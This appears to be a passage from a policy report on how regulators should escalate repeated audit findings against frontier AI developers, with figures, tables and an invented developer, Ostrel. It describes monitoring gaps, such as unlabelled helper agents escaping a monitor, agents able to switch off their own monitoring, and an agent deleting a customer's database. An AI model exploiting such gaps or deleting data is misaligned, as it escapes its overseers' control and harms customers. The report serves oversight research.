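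So evaluators already choose their words carefully, even though none of their findings automatically leads to an order. The companies may also have been thinking about legal risks, because the Federal Trade Commission had disclosed its inquiry into AI companies on 30 September. But Reuters' sources attributed the dispute over publication to trade secrets, which a developer would want to protect even if every audit were advisory.

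#### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and both linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak, who had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood, said he was told only that the problem was how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

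Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, although she had originally been given access for work and had been unable to get it removed. All three considered the official reasons a pretext.

OpenAI denies this. It said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and their misconduct went beyond dealings with an outside evaluator. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," a research leader wrote in an internal memo the company gave to NPR. OpenAI also said it was still finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

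Outsiders cannot judge who is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation. But the dismissals could make other employees more guarded even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. The three dismissed employees warned in a letter to the company's safety leadership that their former colleagues were already becoming more guarded. An engineer who does not know exactly why OpenAI dismissed them cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and may decide to avoid them all.

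### What would make it safer to be candid?

#### Separate channels for learning and enforcement

AI employees could report problems to a neutral body that removes their names and warns other developers, much as NASA does for pilots. As in aviation, a confidential report should not prevent a regulator from acting on the same fault if an auditor finds it independently. Otherwise a company could report an incomplete log in confidence and then claim that nobody could order it to fix the problem.

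Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI, though. NASA receives thousands of reports a month from a large industry. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a detailed account of an escaped agent might immediately identify the company, and perhaps the team. The body might have to delay or combine some reports before publishing them, and share urgent warnings privately.

#### Legal access and independent auditors

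If the law gave auditors a right to enter, a developer could no longer respond to a harsh report by refusing the next visit. The kind of access also matters. Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor could tell when a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different question. Access to the model's internal calculations was decisive, and additional queries could not fully replace it. They used 1,500 small models they had built, so the result may not carry over to frontier systems. Still, it suggests that an auditor who sees only outputs is easier to fool.

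Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. That can also make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Compulsory access should therefore set a minimum, and developers should be free to offer evaluators more.

The Gujarat results also support taking the choice of auditor away from the developer. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a shared fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. She compares the current arrangement to the bond market before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for a favourable credit rating. California has passed a law creating a registry of AI evaluators, but a developer could still pick the most lenient evaluator on it.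 A regulator could instead assign auditors from the registry and have a second team repeat some of their tests.

#### Credit and protection for people who speak up

A regulator can offer a lighter penalty, or more time for repairs, to a developer that discloses a fault before anyone else finds it. The regulator could borrow sensible limits from the FAA's rules, such as denying leniency to a company that already knew the regulator had found the fault. Whistleblowers make this offer more attractive by raising the chance that a hidden fault will come out.

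California's SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against safety staff who take certain serious warnings to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible colleague. The law doesn't list private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who spoke only to METR might have no protection under it. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter calling for independent evaluators to have control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Employees need a matching right to answer an auditor's questions. If a law defined what auditors were entitled to know, staff could share that information without guessing whether they would lose their jobs for it.

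### What remains of the objection

These measures would solve much of the access problem and remove many of the auditors' reasons to soften a report. They would do less to keep people inside the company frank. METR could criticise Anthropic's public claim about its research speed because the company's confidential text admitted more uncertainty. A law could force Anthropic to hand over that text, but it could not make the staff write as honestly next time. If one candid sentence could lead directly to an order, lawyers would have good reason to edit the confidential text to match the public claim.

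A regulator can reduce this risk by penalising a developer for leaving a fault unfixed, not for finding it. An honest internal report would then give the developer a set period for repairs, while hiding the fault could lead to a heavier penalty if it came out. This works best for faults that are easy to correct, like the setting in the alert software. A developer has much more to lose by admitting that its security is too weak to protect its newest model, because the repair might delay the model by months. For such faults, the regulator would have to rely mainly on its own tests and on employees who can safely contradict their employer.

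## When should a repeated finding at an AI developer lead to an order?

A usable rule has to specify when two findings concern the same fault, how long the developer has to fix it, and what happens if the developer does not. No legislature or regulator has adopted such a rule for AI developers. The rule below is this report's own and draws on published proposals. Legislators could reasonably choose different deadlines and thresholds. The rule assumes that a public official has the legal power to give orders.

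*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) comes closest to such a rule. It proposes audits that test whether a developer's researchers understand the work that AI has done for them. If a team fails, the company pauses every release that depends on that work, including internal releases, and an executive must make sure the team fixes the problem by a deadline. A team loses its authority to release anything after repeated failures or a failure in a critical system. The restrictions stay in force during an appeal and end when the auditors verify the fix.

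No developer has tried this, and the company's own managers would enforce it. Each developer would also decide in its safety framework how to escalate failures. Charnock and colleagues likewise leave open when a concern should go to the company's board or to government.

### What counts as the same finding?

Developers replace their models too quickly for most findings to be tied to a particular model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that major releases came about every 110 days. At that rate, a developer would release about three new models between yearly audits, so a finding tied to a single model could not repeat from one audit to the next.

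According to Gomez and colleagues, audit conclusions about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, followed by those about the systems around it (such as logging and access controls), and then those about governance. Wherever possible, an auditor should therefore attach a finding to the control or process that failed.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* instead proposes that a finding should apply only to the version and setting the evaluator examined, not to the developer in general. This makes sense for favourable findings, since a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next. But if faults expired in the same way, a developer could clear its record by releasing a new model. A clean result should lapse when the system changes materially, as Brundage and colleagues also propose, but a fault should stay on the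 record until a test shows it is gone.

A new failure is a repeat if it involves the same control as the first and if properly correcting the first fault everywhere the control operates would have prevented it. A control is the same if it does the same protective job, even if a different model or software now does that job.

The incomplete log from the opening example meets both conditions. The alert software on the new platform had the same setting as before, and a proper correction would have covered every platform. If entries had instead gone missing because the log ran out of storage, changing the alert setting would not have helped, so the auditor should record that as a new finding.

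Some faults lie in a model's behaviour, such as vulnerability to a jailbreak. The practitioners in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) wanted to rerun a successful attack after a fix to check whether it still worked. A finding is repeated if the saved attack, or a trivial variation on it, works on the next model, and new if only a new attack works. But if a developer releases several models in a row that outsiders can jailbreak within hours, the failing control is probably its pre-release testing, and the auditor should write the finding about that.

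An auditor who describes the first fault broadly, for example as a weak safety culture, could count almost any later fault as a repeat. To prevent this, the auditor should record at the start the control, the cause and the test for closing the finding, and should not be able to broaden them later. Gomez and colleagues give a sample finding with most of these parts, in which a company's normal retention rules deleted conversations before investigators could study them. The entry includes a risk rating, a recommendation, an owner and a due date.

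Sometimes an auditor cannot establish the cause because the evidence is inside the company. If the same control fails in the same way within two years after the first finding was closed, the regulator should presume a shared cause unless the developer shows otherwise. With access to its own records, the developer can correct a mistaken presumption more easily than an outsider can prove a shared cause.

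### Does an incident count as a repeat?

An incident counts as a repeat if investigators trace it to a fault that an auditor had already reported and the developer had time to fix. If the incident happens before the deadline for fixing the fault, the developer has not yet failed to comply. But the fault has proved more dangerous than it looked, so the regulator should shorten the deadline.

If nobody knows the cause, the regulator should ask for an outside investigation before deciding whether to issue an order. The investigation should cover earlier incidents and the company's planned repairs, both of which the outside inquiry at OpenAI left out. A developer that reports an incident itself should get a lighter penalty but no extra time to fix the fault.

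### How long should the developer have?

A fixed deadline for correcting a fault, like those for the US government's cloud suppliers, is easy to check. But if a 30-day deadline were the only rule, a developer could release a new model on day 29 with the fault still in place.

Tying the deadline to the next release would prevent that and give the company a strong reason to hurry. But a release deadline on its own is as easy to evade as a ban on releases, and a developer with no release planned would have no deadline.

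Under the rule, a developer has 30 days to fix a serious fault. Until it does, it may not let customers or its own staff use a new model that depends on the faulty control. For a moderate fault, the developer has 90 days and may continue releasing models in the meantime.

Thirty days is enough to fix many software faults. When METR found a bug that left some calls by Anthropic's AI agents unmonitored, the company fixed it in less than 24 hours, according to Charnock and colleagues. Securing a data centre against a foreign intelligence service could take much longer than a month. For such repairs, the regulator could grant one extension, provided the developer adds a temporary protection and meets dated milestones.

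A developer that disputes a finding should get a decision within 21 days. The clock stops during that time, but any hold on releases continues, as it would under Bodkin and colleagues' proposal. Otherwise developers would have a reason to contest every finding, just as mine operators had a reason to contest every violation when an appeal kept it out of the count.

### Who checks the fix?

The auditor that found the fault should do the first retest, because it knows the system and has the original test. If evaluators work permanently inside the company, they can then check whether the correction lasts. These evaluators may grow too close to the company's staff, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that fellow evaluators who work elsewhere review their findings.

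Auditors should retest the control that failed. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if 5 percent of a company's projects would fail an audit, auditors who chose projects at random would need 45 audits for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one failure. Auditors who know where the last fault was can start there. They should repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model, the platform or the agents' permissions in a way that could affect the control.

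Except in an emergency, a second team should settle any disputes and confirm the fault before an official issues an order. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* suggests a panel that took no part in the original evaluation and is paid from a common fund. The official then decides whether to issue the order. A developer that does not give the tester access before the deadline should count as having missed it. Otherwise, refusing access would be the easiest way to avoid failing.

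The extra checking is affordable. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that their most basic level of audit, which takes from several weeks to a few months, would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Retesting a single control should usually cost much less.

### Why a missed deadline matters

A missed deadline leaves the fault unfixed, and it is also evidence about whether the developer is neglectful. Suppose 80 percent of developers are diligent and fix 90 percent of findings on time, while the other 20 percent are neglectful and fix 20 percent on time. If a regulator knows nothing else about a developer, there is a 20 percent chance that the developer is neglectful.

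Now imagine 100 developers with one finding each. Of the 80 diligent ones, 8 miss the deadline. Of the 20 neglectful ones, 16 miss it. So 16 of the 24 developers that miss are neglectful:

(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 ÷ 0.24 = 67%

If each of those 24 then faces a second deadline, 10 percent of the diligent ones and 80 percent of the neglectful ones miss again:

(0.2 × 0.8²) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.1²) = 0.128 ÷ 0.136 = 94%

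Fixes count in the developer's favour in the same way. After one miss and one fix on time, the chance that the developer is neglectful falls to 31 percent. After a second fix on time it falls to 9 percent, lower than where it started. This is a reason to let old findings lapse.

These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The results also depend on two assumptions that may be wrong. One is that a diligent developer that misses the first deadline is no more likely to miss the second. If the repair is hard, it may well miss both. The other is that the auditor is always right. If a finding describes a fault that does not exist, even a diligent developer will appear to miss the deadline, because it has nothing to fix.

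| Assumption | Chance the developer is neglectful after one miss | After two misses |
|---|---|---|
| Every finding is right, and the misses are independent | 67% | 94% |
| A diligent developer that misses once has a 50% chance of missing again | 67% | 76% |
| 30% of findings are wrong, and the two misses concern different findings | 37% | 57% |
| 30% of findings are wrong, and both misses concern the same finding | 37% | 38% |

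The last row matters most for a rule about repeat findings. If the auditor was wrong the first time and nobody else has checked, repeating the finding adds almost no evidence of a fault, because the same mistake explains both results. So a second team has to confirm the fault before a regulator issues an order. Otherwise, the regulator could punish a careful company twice for one auditor's error.

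### When is an order worth its cost?

An order also has to do more good than harm. Suppose it would cost a developer $40 million, mostly in delayed work, and would prevent a harm worth $5 billion. The order is worth its cost if the chance of that harm without it is more than:

$40 million ÷ $5 billion = 0.8%

That chance has two parts, because the harm happens only if the developer leaves the fault unfixed and the fault then causes a disaster. The first part depends on the developer's record. On the original assumptions, a developer with no record has a 24 percent chance of missing its deadline. After one miss, the chance that it will miss the next is 57 percent, and after two it is 76 percent. Dividing 0.8 percent by each of these gives the danger that an unfixed fault must pose before an order is worthwhile:

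| Developer's record | Chance of missing the next deadline | An order is worthwhile if an unfixed fault has more than this chance of causing the harm |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 24% | 3.3% |
| One miss | 57% | 1.4% |
| Two misses | 76% | 1.1% |

Most of the change comes with the first miss, so the regulator gains little by waiting for a second miss when the fault is serious. The calculation assumes that orders always work, but the histories of Wells Fargo and Rikers Island give good reason to doubt that. If only half of orders led to a fix, each figure in the last column would double.

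The least reliable number is the chance that an unfixed fault causes a disaster. An expert who estimated it at 0.1 percent could not easily refute one who estimated it at 10 percent. Even METR's estimates of the pace of Anthropic's research, which is far easier to measure, varied widely. Anthropic's own risk reports describe the danger in words such as "very low" and "low", which cannot be put into a formula.

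Regulators should therefore use the arithmetic to choose between responses rather than try to calculate this probability in each case. An order that costs $2 million, perhaps to correct a log and pay for a test, is worth it if the chance of the $5 billion harm is above 0.04 percent. Halting training at a cost of $400 million is worth it only if the chance is above 8 percent. People who disagree widely about the danger can often agree on the cheaper order, so it should come first.

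### Which faults should skip the early steps?

The regulator should skip the earlier steps and issue an order if a fault could cause irreversible harm before a normal deadline expires. Examples are a way for outsiders to steal a dangerous model, a missing biological-weapons filter on a model that millions of people use, and agents that can turn off their own monitoring. The regulator should do the same if a developer gives an auditor false evidence, because it can no longer rely on what the developer says about the repair.

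*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes a draft bill in which Anthropic suggests a much higher threshold. The government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model, and that risk could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. That test may be reasonable for banning a model, but it is too demanding for an order to close a security hole, because an auditor can show that a protection does not work long before anyone can show that a catastrophe is imminent.

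The first order in such a case should only require the developer to contain the danger, for instance by disconnecting a server or restricting access to a model. The full repair can follow on a longer deadline. If containment costs $2 million and the possible harm is $100 billion, a 1 in 50,000 chance of that harm is enough to justify containment. The developer should get a prompt hearing afterwards, so that a mistaken order does not last long.

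### The response to each kind of finding

The table combines severity with recurrence. A finding counts as a repeat here if the developer missed its deadline or the fault returned within two years of a fix. Most of the responses appear in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study of seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals. Its model for government-enforced AI security includes corrective action plans, graduated penalties, suspension of operations and public disclosure of noncompliance.

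| Severity | First finding | First repeat | Second repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: a record or procedure falls short, but every protection works | The auditor recommends a fix, and the developer replies in writing | The auditor publishes the finding as unresolved | The auditor checks whether it is part of a larger fault |
| Moderate: one protection is weaker, but another covers the gap | The developer has 90 days to fix it | The regulator issues a warning and approves a corrective plan with a 30-day limit | The regulator issues an order with daily penalties |
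| Serious: an essential protection does not work | The developer has 30 days and may not put a new model that depends on the protection into use before the fix | The regulator issues an order with daily penalties and freezes the affected activity at its current level | The regulator suspends the affected activity until the developer passes an independent test |
| Critical: irreversible harm could follow before a normal deadline | The regulator orders the developer to contain the danger within 72 hours | The regulator suspends the affected activity and imposes penalties | The regulator suspends all similar activity at the company |

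Minor faults should never lead to an order by themselves, because a regulator that escalated every imperfect form would invite the bankers' complaint about paperwork. The auditor should grade a fault's severity before looking up the developer's record, so that a bad history does not make a small fault look large. The regulator also needs its own list of minimum protections. Otherwise, a developer could lower the grade of a fault by removing a promise from its safety framework.

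Each response is a default. The official may choose a milder or harsher one, but must give written reasons and get a senior colleague's approval, much as staff at the US nuclear regulator do.

### An invented developer

Suppose the rule is in force in 2028, and an auditor records three findings at an invented developer, Ostrel, on 6 March.

The first finding is that Ostrel's monitor reads an AI agent's activity only if it carries a certain label. Helper agents, which other agents start, have no label, so nobody monitors them. The auditor grades this flaw as serious, and Ostrel has until 5 April to fix it. Charnock and colleagues describe a similar flaw that METR found at Anthropic, where changing one setting relabelled an agent's activity and hid it from the monitor.

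The second finding is that Ostrel deletes suspicious conversations after 14 days, often before its investigators have read them. Live monitoring still catches the most dangerous ones, so the auditor grades the finding as moderate and sets a deadline of 4 June. On 18 April, Ostrel starts keeping the conversations for 90 days instead. The auditor confirms on 2 May that they are still there and closes the finding, so the regulator doesn't have to act.

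The third finding, which the auditor also grades as serious, is that Ostrel's chatbot gave dangerous biological instructions in 9 of 200 attempts. Ostrel disputes this on 10 March, arguing that all nine answers contain only what undergraduates learn from textbooks. A second team with biological expertise reads the answers and agrees with Ostrel on 31 March. The regulator withdraws the finding, so it does not count against the company. But Ostrel had planned to release a new version of the chatbot on 27 March, and the auditor's mistake delayed it by four days.

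Ostrel labels its helper agents on 3 April and reports that it has fixed the monitor. The auditor repeats the original test, which the monitor passes. The auditor then starts agents in other ways and finds that those launched by a timer still have no label. Ostrel replies that this is a new fault and asks for another 30 days.

The official looks at the cause recorded in March, which was that the monitor ignores any activity without a label. Fixing that cause would have covered agents launched by a timer, so Ostrel has missed its deadline. A second team gets the same test result on 13 April. After a hearing, the official issues an order on 24 April. Ostrel has 30 days to make the monitor cover every agent, labelled or not, and may not give its agents more computing power until it does.

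On 15 May Ostrel changes its systems so that an agent without a label cannot run. An independent tester tries 20 ways to start one, and none works. The official lifts the freeze on 24 May. When Ostrel introduces a new model in September, the auditor runs the saved tests again, and the monitor passes.

On 9 January 2029 one of Ostrel's agents deletes part of a customer's database. The monitor raises an alert within a minute, but nobody reads it for six hours because no one is on duty at night. Ostrel reports the incident and argues that it is not a repeat. The official agrees, because the monitor worked and no correction to it would have provided night staff. The auditor records a new serious finding about the response to alerts, and Ostrel has 30 days to fix it.
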